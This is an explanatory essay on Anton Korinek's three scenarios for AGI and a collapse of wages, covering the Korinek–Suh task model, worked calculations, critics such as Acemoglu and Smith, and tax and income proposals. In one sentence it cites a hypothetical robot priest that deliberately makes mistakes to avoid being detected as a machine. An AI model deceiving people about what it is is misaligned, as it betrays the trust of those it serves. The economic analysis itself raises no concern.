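# Korinek's three scenarios for an AGI future and wage collapse

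## The December 2023 article and its three scenarios

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), a four-page article by the economist Anton Korinek, describes three scenarios for how artificial intelligence could affect economic output and wages. In the first, AI resembles earlier technologies. In the other two, it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do any intellectual task a human can, after 20 years in one and five in the other. In both AGI scenarios, wages rise for a while and then plummet, even as the economy grows much faster than before. Korinek argues that governments should prepare for all three scenarios because nobody knows which will happen.

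The article appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, the December 2023 issue of *Finance & Development*, a quarterly magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The masthead carries the usual notice that authors' opinions are not necessarily IMF policy. Several other economists in the same issue had a different view of where AI was heading.

### The author and the moment

Korinek is a professor of economics at the University of Virginia who spent his early career studying financial crises. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, dates Korinek's turn to AI to 2015, when he was watching the technology improve quickly and had just become a father. At the time of the article, he also led work on the economics of AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced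 AI* (2026) reported that he was taking leave from his university to join a research institute run by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. Unlike the 2023 article, his newer scenarios do not predate that job.

A year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists were still working out its significance. Korinek pointed out that the chatbot followed a decade in which the computing power used to train the most advanced systems had doubled every six months, and he saw reason to think that progress might speed up.

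Korinek takes his dates from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for today's neural networks. After leaving Google in spring 2023, Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He had earlier expected this to take 30 to 50 years. His new forecast was "five to 20 years but without much confidence" (quoted in The Next Web, *When will AGI arrive?*, 2023). Korinek and Suh (2024) state that the two AGI scenarios in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the paper that contains the model behind the article, span Hinton's range.

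The figures of five and 20 years are the two ends of a guess by Hinton, not the result of economic reasoning. Korinek's article repeats the range without Hinton's disclaimer, although it notes that some AI researchers are sceptical. Hinton was also forecasting when machines would overtake human intelligence, which is not quite the same as when they could do every job.

### Tasks, wages and capital

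Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive guide to Korinek's later work, uses the example of a nurse. AI may leave some of the nurse's tasks unchanged, help with others, take over a few completely and create some new ones. A machine can therefore do a good part of a nurse's work without reducing the number of nurses.

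The competitive wage is the wage in a market without frictions, and it equals what one more unit of labour adds to output. Suppose ten bakers produce bread worth $10,000 a week and an eleventh would raise this to $10,600. Bakers will then earn about $600 a week, not the $1,000 that each produces on average. Much of the argument depends on this difference, because average output can rise while the contribution of one more person falls.

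The return on capital is what one more unit of machines, buildings or computing equipment earns per period. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from a labour share of 60 percent for the United States.

### Is there a ceiling on human work?

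Korinek begins by asking whether there is an upper limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do. The article's first chart shows two possible answers. In each, a curve shows how human work tasks are distributed from simple to complex, and automation advances from the simple end. Complexity here means the amount of computation a machine needs to do a task, which can differ a lot from how hard the task feels. Korinek and Suh note that adding up a spreadsheet takes a computer almost no computation, while walking on two legs over uneven ground takes a great deal.

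If there is no ceiling, the curve continues forever. Machines take over more and more tasks, but people can always move to harder ones. This fits the record since the Industrial Revolution, in which workers left simple tasks to machines and moved into more complex ones. Anyone who extrapolates from that record will expect the pattern to continue.

The rival view is that the curve ends somewhere, because the brain is a physical device that processes information, turning sights and sounds into actions, thoughts and emotions. On this view, even creativity and intuition come from neural circuits, and biology limits what those circuits can do. Machines that keep improving will therefore eventually pass the end of the curve. Korinek thought they might be close, because the leading AI models of 2023 were by many measures already near the brain in computational complexity, and machines can exchange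 information far faster than people can through speech and the senses.

I find it hard to see how anyone could dispute that the brain is finite.

But even if a ceiling exists, it could be well above anything machines reach in 20 years, and a model with as much computation as a brain may not have a brain's abilities. Cost matters too. In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (2023), a written statement to the US Senate a month before the article, Korinek predicted that wages would fall if AI systems could do the work and were also cheaper.

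In the same statement, Korinek answered the objection that economies have always created new jobs to replace the old ones. He argued that new jobs recombine abilities people already have, so machines that acquire all those abilities will be as good as people at the new jobs too. For instance, writing prompts for chatbots is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. If he is right, two centuries of job creation are weak evidence of what would happen once machines have every human ability, because machines lacked some of those abilities throughout that period. His argument does not show that machines will acquire them all.

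### The three scenarios

Each scenario combines one of these views with a date. The last two columns give the results that Korinek took from the model.

| Scenario | Ceiling on task complexity | When AI can do all work tasks | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, business as usual | No | Never | Grows as in past decades | Keep rising |
| II, baseline AGI | Yes | After 20 years | Grows much faster | Rise, then plummet as AGI nears |
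| III, aggressive AGI | Yes | Within five years | Grows much faster, and sooner | Rise briefly, then plummet |

In the business-as-usual scenario, AI still displaces workers, but they move into jobs that are on average more productive than the ones they lost. Counted from the article's publication, the baseline AGI scenario ends in 2043 and the aggressive one in 2028.

Korinek gave each scenario a probability of more than 10 percent and called himself highly uncertain. These minimums put the two AGI scenarios together above 20 percent and business as usual below 80 percent, and they leave most of the probability unassigned. The article does not say which scenario is most likely, even though it calls AGI in 20 years the "baseline". In the slides for an October 2024 lecture in Vienna, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), he kept the 10 percent minimum and changed the aggressive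 timeline to three to five years.

The article defines AGI as AI that can perform any *intellectual* task a human can, but in Scenario II, AGI means the ability to perform all human *work* tasks. Scenario III uses the same definition as Scenario II, with a shorter timeline. Only the second definition covers the physical tasks in plumbing, nursing and warehouse work. Korinek and Suh also use both definitions, "all tasks" in their abstract and "all cognitive tasks" in their introduction. In a footnote, they defend moving between the two by arguing that the automation of physical work is also limited largely by computation. The Vienna slides make the point more briefly: "Robotics is not far behind".

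That may be true, but it is an extra assumption, and it matters most in the five-year scenario, where robots have very little time to catch up. Korinek was more careful in his Senate testimony, where the aggressive scenario covered only cognitive work and he expected white-collar jobs to disappear significantly faster than blue-collar ones. Cognitive workers' wages would tend towards the cost of running AI systems, and wages for all human labour would follow only once advanced robots could do virtually every other job.

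### Why wages rise and then fall

The article's second chart plots output and competitive wages in the three scenarios, using a model that Korinek built with the economist Donghyun Suh. Output rises rapidly in the AGI scenarios because labour no longer constrains it. Firms can build more machines whenever it is profitable, while a new worker takes about two decades to grow up.

Wages rise at first for a related reason. While some tasks still need a person, cheap machine work on all the others makes those few tasks the bottleneck, so one more worker adds a lot to output. As machines take over more of the remaining tasks, people crowd into what is left and labour becomes less scarce. Eventually, one more worker adds only as much as one more unit of capital, and the wage falls to that level. "Collapse" here refers to this fall. The wage does not go to zero, and the model does not predict mass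 unemployment.

Korinek's third finding is that the boom in output and the collapse in wages have the same cause, the replacement of scarce labour by more abundant machines. This matters to him because it means that, unlike in a recession, the economy has more money with which to compensate workers when their wages fall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that national income is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. Machines then raise income to 300 while total wages drop to 20. Bringing workers back up to 60 would take 40 out of the 280 that now goes to the owners of capital, who would keep 240, six times what they had before. The Vienna slides summarise the idea as "Use a slice of the extra Y to compensate the L", where Y is output and L is labour.

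This shows only that compensation would be affordable. Someone would still have to tax the gains and redistribute them, and Korinek told the Senate that shared prosperity does not come about automatically. Redistribution is harder across borders, because the new profits may appear in a different country from the one where workers lose their wages. Korinek called the challenge "most severe for global income distribution".

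### The article's caveats

Korinek describes the chart as "an illustration of possibilities" and lists many reservations. The model assumes an efficient economy in which labour earns competitive returns. This simplification matters because wages in such an economy adjust and people stay in work, so the chart can show falling pay but not unemployment. In a real economy, where employers are slow to cut wages, some of the same shock would probably appear as unemployment.

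AGI might also spread more slowly than the technology allows. Firms take time to reorganise, regulators may step in, and chip shortages can limit how much capital anyone can build. Most of these obstacles would delay the fall in wages without preventing it.

People may choose to keep human priests, judges and lawmakers even when machines could do the work. Korinek writes that such "nostalgic" jobs could sustain demand for human labour in perpetuity. In his Senate statement, however, he thought it "questionable" that they would create enough demand to keep wages at their current level.

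### What governments should do

The policy advice rests on the uncertainty at least as much as on the wage result. Investors who cannot tell which asset will do well hold a portfolio, and Korinek wants governments to treat economic plans the same way and hedge across the scenarios. In practice this means stress-testing existing institutions against each one and reforming those that would fail. A pension system that depends on payroll taxes (my example, not one from the article)

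 would cope with business as usual, but in either AGI scenario its revenue would shrink along with wages.

Some of the reforms he suggests are gradual, such as changing the tax system and expanding the social safety net. Others are new programmes, such as a small basic income, a regular payment to everyone that governments can scale up when necessary. In his Senate statement, Korinek argued that a large basic income would be a poor choice under business as usual, because the existing safety net targets people in need better and at lower cost. But a system for paying everyone takes a long time to build, so he proposed a "seed UBI" (universal basic income) that would pay a nominal sum for now and grow automatically if one of the AGI scenarios came about.

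He also wants policymakers to have teams of experts repeat the scenario planning regularly and revise the probabilities each time. For the United States, he had asked for a commission on which AI experts would write the scenarios and economists would work out the consequences, including how to raise tax revenue if labour's role declines. He also asked that the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services produce an operational plan for reform within 12 months.

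The experts would watch four groups of indicators to judge which scenario is unfolding. Technological benchmarks give the most direct measure of how well AI performs a wide range of work tasks. Investment in research, talent and computer chips shows how much of society's resources are going into AI development. Adoption across the economy shows whether businesses find the systems useful. Productivity statistics and labour market trends would eventually show the effects on the wider economy, but later than the other indicators.

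Wages are a particularly bad early signal because they rise at first in all three scenarios. A government that waited for pay to fall would learn that it was on an AGI path only once the collapse had begun. It would have to rely mostly on benchmarks, investment and adoption instead. The article gives no thresholds for these, so a finance ministry that followed the advice would have to decide for itself what benchmark score or level of investment should make it scale up the basic income.

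## The model behind the wage collapse, March 2024

The wage curves in the 2023 article come from a model that Korinek and Suh set out in full in March 2024. It describes how firms divide work between people and machines, and derives wages from that division. The model uses data mainly to set its starting point, an economy in which workers receive about two-thirds of income. The rest follows from assumptions about how fast machines take over tasks and how fast their owners build more machines.

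### Work as a collection of small tasks

Korinek and Suh break work down into "atomistic tasks," which are far smaller than the tasks in a job description. O*NET, a US database of occupations, lists teaching economic theory as one task. The model divides it into recalling the theories, putting them in order, making slides, producing speech, decoding a student's question, and reading students' facial expressions.

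The list of these tasks never grows, because the model assumes, as Korinek argues, that new jobs only recombine old abilities. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, cite an estimate that 63.5 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940, but in the model none of those jobs added a task. The claim is hard to check because nobody has written the list out. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, agree that human capabilities are finite, but they warn that anyone who extrapolates from the O*NET tasks AI can do today may badly underestimate how far away full automation is, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing.

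Output requires all the tasks, and they are complements, so more of one adds little without more of the others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can shift between tasks. Any value below 1 makes the scarcest task a bottleneck. The paper sets σ at 0.5, so when a task's relative cost rises 10 percent, firms cut its relative use by only about 5 percent.

In the model, people can do every task, while machines can do every task below a certain complexity and none above it. This threshold rises exponentially, as computing power does. Φ is the share of tasks below the threshold.

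### When labour stops being scarce

Take an economy with K units of capital and L units of labour. While workers are scarce, firms keep them for the tasks that machines cannot do. Each automated task then gets K/Φ units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labour. Workers earn more than capital as long as a human task gets less labour than an automated task gets capital, which is the same as

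K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

As Φ rises, capital has to cover more tasks and labour has fewer left. Eventually firms have more workers than the remaining human tasks need, and they assign the surplus workers to tasks that machines also do. A worker there adds exactly what one more unit of capital would add, so both earn the same return, which in the model is the productivity parameter A. The wage collapse is the fall of the wage to A.

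Machines may still be unable to do some tasks when labour stops being scarce. The condition for this does not include σ, so the point at which it happens is the same however strongly the tasks depend on each other.

### A worked example

Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5, σ at 0.5, K at 4.6 and L at 1, and they start with 60.8 percent of tasks already automated. With these values, the wage while labour is scarce is

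w = A(1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]².

The table applies the paper's formulas with capital fixed at 4.6. The paper does not print these figures; they are our calculation.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 82.1% and above | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

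Output rises by 31 percent and the wage falls by about 64 percent. Once automation passes 82.1 percent, further automation has no effect unless capital also increases.

Automation affects the wage in two opposing ways. The productivity effect raises it because plentiful capital replaces scarce labour, while the displacement effect lowers it because workers crowd into the remaining tasks. At the start of the example, one more percentage point of automation raises the wage by about 4.4 percent through productivity and lowers it by about 5.1 percent through displacement. With 80 percent of tasks automated, the gain falls to 0.6 percent and the loss rises to 10 percent.

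With capital fixed, the wage peaks at about 58 percent automation, just below the level at which the simulations begin, so it falls from the start. Trammell and Korinek call the initial rise in wages robust, but in this calibration it depends on owners adding machines.

The fall can be more abrupt than in the table. Korinek and Suh also plot a case with ten units of capital per worker and a σ of 0.2. Wages climb steeply until about 80 percent of tasks are automated, then drop by some 85 percent, starting when automation reaches about 83 percent. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, two years after the article, Korinek used this chart to show that automation could benefit workers for a long time and then suddenly stop. He stressed that it was one simulation with particular parameter values.

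### The race with capital

The return on capital triples over the course of the table, and owners respond by building more machines. Each addition to the capital stock, K, raises the level of automation at which labour stops being scarce. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation.

Korinek and Suh prove that the wage must lie between two paths, whatever households choose to save. Capital never grows on the lower path, while on the upper path it adjusts at once until its return is back to 14 percent a year, enough to cover 10 percent depreciation and a 4 percent discount rate. With 80 percent of tasks automated, their formulas give a wage of 0.62 on the lower path and about 4.16 on the upper one. The higher wage would require about 22 units of capital, nearly five times the initial stock. At full automation the wage is 0.50 on both paths, so no amount of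 saving can prevent the collapse.

If task complexity has no upper limit, the outcome depends on speed. Proposition 7 in the paper covers an economy in which machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. The key number is the long-run growth rate of capital when nearly all tasks are automated:

(A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 18 percent a year.

Here ρ is the discount rate, δ is depreciation, and η measures how strongly households prefer steady consumption to a jump in the future. This gives three ranges.

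| Remaining tasks automated each year | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|
| Up to 9 percent | Grow at twice the rate of automation |
| 9 to 18 percent | Grow, but more slowly the faster automation goes |
| More than 18 percent | Fall to 0.50 and stay there |

Business as usual assumes 1 percent, which gives wage growth of 2 percent. At 9 percent, wages would grow by 18 percent a year, the fastest rate possible in this model. At 15 percent they would grow by 6. Between 9 and 18 percent, the labour share goes to zero even though wages keep rising. (The proposition itself has it going to one, but this looks like a slip, because the proof in the appendix gives zero.)

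An endless supply of human tasks is therefore not enough to protect workers. Korinek and Suh write in their National Bureau of Economic Research abstract that there is always enough work if automation is slow enough. This condition concerns long-run rates, so wages could still fall for years even if automation meets it.

### The four simulations

The simulations use the same economy and vary only the path of Φ. Under business as usual, output grows by about 2 percent a year. Wages and the income of capital owners rise at almost the same rate, and the labour share declines slightly.

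In the baseline AGI scenario, the share of tasks left to people falls at a constant rate of about two percentage points a year, from 39 percent to zero over 20 years. Wages grow slightly and then collapse before year 20. Output growth settles at 18 percent a year, which doubles the economy about every four years, while the wage stays at 0.50.

In the aggressive AGI scenario, automation rises by about eight percentage points a year, and wages collapse after about three years. With no new capital, they would collapse once automation passed 82.1 percent, after 2.7 years, so investment delays the collapse very little. Investment causes a longer delay in the baseline scenario, where the same calculation gives a collapse around year 11, but the labour share in the simulation starts to fall rapidly only after year 14.

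Korinek left the fourth simulation out of the article. In it, a burst of automation takes over a large share of human tasks within a few years, for instance because AI can do cognitive work, but an endless tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse much as they do in the aggressive AGI scenario. But owners keep building machines, and around year nine there is enough capital to make labour scarce again, so wages start to rise. As a rough illustration, if automation jumped to 90 percent and stopped, labour would become scarce again once the economy had more than nine units of capital per worker, about twice the initial 4.6.

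The omission matters because this may be the most realistic of the fast scenarios. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) wrote that robots able to do any human task would probably take longer than five years. That is hard to reconcile with an aggressive AGI scenario in which machines do all work within five years. A burst that automates office work and leaves much physical work to people fits his estimate better. It ends with rising wages, although most households could not wait nine years for them. It is also unclear whether the burst would be big enough, because Korinek said in his lecture that purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20 percent of the economy.

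### Extensions that change the result

Scarce resources worsen the outlook for workers. Korinek and Suh add a factor in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it 10 percent of income. Even under business as usual, wages then peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The fixed resource limits how much capital is worth building, so automation always outpaces capital accumulation eventually. The wage settles at 0.14 instead of 0.50. Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will impose a hard limit in the foreseeable future, since natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income today and their share is not noticeably rising. But they find that even a mild constraint worsens the outlook for wages.

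Automated research has the opposite effect. The wage can never fall below A, so if machines speed up science and A grows, the wage grows with it, even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh show that enough automation of both production and research leads to a singularity, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. In their simulation this happens soon after year 10. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a singularity within six years by fully automating software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to slow such an explosion eventually, but they did not model the two forces together.

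Faster research helps workers in this model because A raises the productivity of people and machines alike, but it would not help them in every case. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots improve faster than the equipment people use. Owners then move capital from that equipment into robots, and wages can fall while output grows.

Wages can also keep growing if society reserves enough "nostalgic" jobs for people. Korinek and Juelfs argue that these jobs will survive only if customers can tell a person from a machine, still want the person when the machine's record is as good or better, and have enough income to pay for the person's work. They are not confident that any of these conditions will hold. A robot priest with more emotional intelligence than a human one might deliberately make a few mistakes to avoid detection, and people may find it hard to defend a human judge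 who is measurably less fair than a machine. By 2024 Korinek had added therapy, childcare, sport, the performing arts and the oversight of AI itself to the work that might stay human for longer, though he expected demand for much of it to erode too.

A government could get a similar result by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh simulate a planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible. The planner lets the baseline AGI scenario run until year 14, then limits automation to 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Wages grow at a long-run rate of 18 percent instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first but grows until the economy produces only a tiny fraction of what it would have under full automation.

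All these versions treat workers as identical. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ, machines overtake the less skilled workers first, and those workers' wages drop to A. Wages keep rising for workers who can still do what machines cannot, but there are fewer of them every year.

### What the collapse depends on

A permanent wage collapse depends mainly on the assumption of full automation, unless automation is extremely fast or resources are fixed. On the path where capital adjusts at once, the wage rises without limit as Φ approaches 100 percent, then drops to 0.50 when Φ reaches it. In a simpler model without scarce resources, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that if machines are very good but imperfect substitutes for people, abundant capital still makes labour more valuable and wages rise rapidly with output. Even a small amount of work that only people can do could therefore keep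 wages rising, provided that investment keeps up.

The model also includes a constant, A. It never changes in the four simulations, so the wage stagnation after the collapse in the AGI scenarios is an assumption, not a finding. The long-run growth figure of 18 percent also depends on A. A value of 0.5 means that each unit of capital in a fully automated economy adds half its own value to output every year, about three times what it earns at the start of the worked example. If A were 0.3 and the other parameters in the growth formula stayed the same, long-run growth would be 8 percent.

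The last assumption is that one unit of capital can replace one unit of labour as soon as a task becomes simple enough for machines. In practice, the first machines to do a job may cost far more than the worker. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that if replacing a worker cost $1 billion at first and that cost halved every two years, it would take about 40 years to fall to $1,000.

How far wages fall also depends on how many units of capital a worker is worth, which cannot be determined from today's data. Trammell and Korinek show that the same observations of the current economy are compatible with very different wages after full automation. If a worker turned out to be worth three units of capital, the wage would settle at 1.50, above the worked example's starting wage of 1.40, so there would be no lasting fall in wages.

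## Economists' objections and proposals for policy, 2024 to 2026

Few economists have replied to the 2023 article directly. Most of the debate concerns the model that Korinek built with Suh, or the general idea that AI could make human labour much less valuable. The editor's letter in Finance & Development did not mention the wage collapse and presented the article as advice to prepare for several futures and revise plans as events unfold. Korinek gave a talk under the article's title in Vienna in September 2024, and in a lecture there a month later he referred listeners to the article.

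Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) cites Korinek's model alongside much lower estimates by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. The citation is weak evidence that outsiders accept the model, because Korinek had joined Anthropic's research institute by then.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, quotes Korinek's view that labour could become "optional for the economy". A chart in the same report reduces the wider dispute to when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. The Carnegie Endowment puts Korinek among "the alarmed", Acemoglu among "the patient" and, with an asterisk, the MIT labour economist David Autor among "the excited".

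### Is AGI the wrong case to plan for?

In the article before Korinek's in the magazine, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that innovation always raises productivity but spreads prosperity only when machines complement workers instead of replacing them. They want policies that push AI in that direction, such as giving workers a say in how firms use it. Unlike Korinek, who takes the technology's path as given in his article and asks how governments should respond, they treat that path as a choice.

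Acemoglu also doubts that the effects will be large. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI will profitably affect, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14 percent.

The first of these numbers is close to Korinek's business-as-usual scenario (Scenario I), which automates 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, or about 3.7 percent of all tasks over a decade. His baseline AGI scenario automates about 20 percent in the same time. The two economists measure tasks somewhat differently, but Acemoglu's estimate is essentially an argument that the next decade will look like Scenario I. It has little bearing on whether human work has a ceiling. It also relies on early experiments with chatbots and similar tools, so it cannot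 show what much more capable systems would do.

Acemoglu has since sounded more worried about jobs. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. The economist Bharat Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, describes a Wall Street Journal panel of 16 economists who all expected AI to raise productivity. Five, including Acemoglu and Chandar, predicted a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two growth. Chandar stressed that he did not expect a "jobs bloodbath".

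In June 2026 the same newspaper interviewed Korinek, Autor and Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale for a debate listed by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative (2026) as *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*. Autor had argued in 2024 that AI could let people with less training do work reserved for doctors, lawyers and other experts. Korinek accepts the early evidence that AI helps less experienced workers most, but he sees it as the beginning of a general fall in the value of skills. Both could be right for a time, since a nurse who can use AI to do some of a doctor's work benefits until AI can do that work without the nurse.

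In the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, Gimbel said that the pressing question about the coming shock was "how painful is it going to be?" This is a good criticism of the model, which keeps everyone in work and so leaves out most of what makes a transition painful, namely months without a job, moving house and starting again in a junior job.

Scenario planning is still justified despite these objections. Regulators test banks against recessions they consider unlikely, and Korinek asks for similar treatment of an outcome he thinks has a more than 10 percent chance of happening. But the sceptics have a point about how much money and attention AGI should get relative to smaller shocks, and the 2023 article gives no guidance on that.

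### Does comparative advantage protect pay?

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024) that people can keep earning good money even if AI becomes better than them at everything. He reasoned that computing power will still be limited and its owners will want to use it where it is most valuable, leaving people the tasks in which their disadvantage is smallest.

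Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 legal briefs or translate 200 documents, while a person can write one brief or translate ten documents. The person is worse at both but should translate, because ten translations save a twentieth of an hour of machine time. If an hour of machine time costs $1,000, the person can earn up to $50 an hour. If firms build more machines and the price drops to $40, the person has the same comparative advantage but can earn at most $2 an hour.

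Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people have something useful to do, but it does not set the wage. Korinek similarly replies to Smith that trade benefits both sides, but the terms of trade can turn against one of them. He compares workers to horses, which still have a comparative advantage over the combustion engine at some things but have lost most of their economic value. In a 2025 essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argued that wages could even fall below what a person needs to live on, because huge numbers of machine workers would compete with people for scarce resources.

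The Korinek and Suh model leads to the same conclusion. In the worked example, everyone has a job throughout, and before labour stops being scarce they all do tasks that machines cannot do. Their wage still falls from 1.40 to 0.62 by the time machines do 80 percent of tasks. The model is a less useful test of Smith's argument after full automation, because it then assumes a worker and a unit of capital are equally good at every task, so neither has the comparative advantage his argument depends on.

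Smith's strongest point is that machine time could stay expensive if demand for AI grew as fast as the supply of chips and electricity. His argument therefore depends on the future price of computing, which Korinek expects to keep falling. Korinek notes that a leading Nvidia chip cost about $60,000 in 2024 and says he is "certain" that the same computing power will be much cheaper within a few years.

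### Could wages end up above today's level?

In the model, a wage collapse means that wages fall to the return on capital, but economic theory does not imply that this return must be below today's wage. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation would raise growth and lower the labour share in almost any model, but that wages may rise or fall. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If the labour share fell from 60 to 6 percent, output per worker would have to grow tenfold to keep the average wage unchanged. At 18 percent growth a year, that would take about 14 years.

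According to Trammell and Korinek, whether output grows faster than labor's share of income falls depends on the importance of natural resources, the direction of technical change and returns to scale. If a bigger economy is also more productive, each worker gains from its size.

Wages plummet and stay low in both AGI scenarios in Korinek's 2023 article, so a reader would not learn that a survey he co-wrote that year leaves open whether AGI would raise or lower wages. The article calls its chart an illustration, but a fourth line showing high wages after AGI would have made the uncertainty much clearer.

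Wages can end up lower even if workers are free to leave the automated economy and trade only with each other, because they would still need capital to carry on as before. In the worked example, the old economy used 4.6 units of capital per worker and produced 2.14. After the collapse, each unit earns 0.50 in the automated economy, so workers would have to pay 2.30 to rent the capital they used before, which is more than they could produce with it.

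Korinek explains the long rise in wages since the Industrial Revolution in a similar way. Before it, output depended mainly on land and labour. Land was scarce, and population growth kept pushing pay back towards subsistence. Industrial economies could multiply their capital but not their workers, so labour became the bottleneck and its pay rose about 20-fold along with output. He writes output after AGI as

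Y = A·F(K, L + M),

where K is ordinary capital, L is human labour and M is machines that can do the same work. Because L and M simply add up, one more machine is as good as one more person, and labour is no longer the bottleneck.

Korinek expects computers and robots to become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food. A worker whose pay bought more software but less housing might be unable to pay the rent, even if their wage had risen after adjusting for the official price index.

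### Taxing the gains

Korinek proposes to compensate workers with "a small sliver" of the additional output. The worked example suggests that the amount needed would be rather large at first. Raising the wage from 0.50 back to 1.40 takes 0.90, which is 32 percent of the output of 2.80 and 39 percent of the income from capital. Owners would still keep 1.40, nearly twice the 0.74 they had before.

If output then grew by 18 percent a year, the same payment would take about 17 percent of it after four years and less than 5 percent after twelve. But in the growth formula from Korinek and Suh's paper, a permanent 39 percent tax on capital income would cut long-run growth from 18 to about 8 percent a year, so a government would do better to lower the rate as the economy expanded. Compensation is hardest to afford just after the collapse, when people need it most. The problem is worse in the aggressive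 AGI scenario because the economy has had only three years to grow.

Most governments also rely heavily on taxing labour, which would raise less if wages collapsed. Korinek wrote in 2024 that they would have to shift taxation from labour to capital, including AI-related assets, or to new kinds of value-added tax. He developed the idea with the economist Lee Lockwood in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), which divides the problem into two stages. While AI displaces workers but people still buy most of what the economy produces, taxes on consumption can replace taxes on wages. If autonomous AI systems later absorb a growing share of resources, human consumption becomes too small a tax base and governments have to tax the AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a natural stock, because taking too much now leaves less to tax later.

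Benefits, like taxes, are tied to work. Pensions usually depend on years of work, unemployment benefits on having lost a job, and health insurance, in many countries, on having an employer. Korinek wants new forms of support that do not depend on work. His Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI* (Korinek 2026), lists universal basic capital, which gives people assets, alongside universal basic income, which gives them cash.

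Basic capital makes particular sense in his model because the wage collapse hurts only people who own too little capital to offset their lost wages. In the worked example, a worker loses 0.90 in wages, while each unit of capital earns 0.34 more. A worker with about 2.65 units, a little under 60 percent of the average holding, would break even, but most households own far less.

### Steering AI towards workers

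Acemoglu and Johnson's remedy also appears in Korinek's work with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz. They studied whether governments should encourage technologies that raise the incomes of the lowest earners and discourage those that hurt them, for example by taxing robots. According to the summary in Korinek's keynote, they concluded that governments should do so whenever redistribution is costly. Taxes and transfers always waste something, so preventing some of the inequality can cost less than correcting all of it afterwards.

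Their second result is that steering becomes less powerful and less desirable as labour's role in the economy declines. With the worked example's numbers, a technology that raises wages by 5 percent gives workers an extra 3.3 percent of national income when the labour share is 66 percent, but only 0.9 percent when the share is 18 percent. If choosing that technology reduces output by 2 percent, it is a good bargain for workers only at the higher labour share.

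So steering is a policy for business as usual and for the early years of an AGI scenario. This resolves some of the dispute with Acemoglu and Johnson, whose proposals would do the most good in the world they expect. But it leaves a difficult question about timing, because a government that steered successfully might also delay AGI, and Korinek's second result takes the decline of labour as given.

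### Policies for more than one future

By summer 2026, many economists had adopted Korinek's method without necessarily accepting his forecast. In July, more than 200 economists and AI figures signed a statement calling for immediate work on the institutions needed to steer AI (Fortune, 2026). That month, Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) analysed how a set of long-term scenarios would affect US federal debt and concluded that policies robust to different scenarios would be "especially valuable".

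In *Economic Policy for AGI*, from Google DeepMind's institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess each of eleven policies on its durability across scenarios, its effects on welfare and democratic agency, and its feasibility. A Google DeepMind paper with the same title covers 24 measures and outcomes ranging from mild shocks to an economy without human labour. It used an automated evaluation by multiple agents, which is a quick way to compare many policies but not strong evidence for any of them. The paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax.

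A negative income tax pays people with low earnings and gradually reduces the payment as they earn more. Suppose it guarantees $20,000 and takes back 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone who earns $50,000 receives nothing. If that person's pay drops by 64 percent, as in the worked example, they earn $18,000 and receive a payment of $11,000. Payments rise automatically when wages fall, so nobody has to decide which scenario has arrived.

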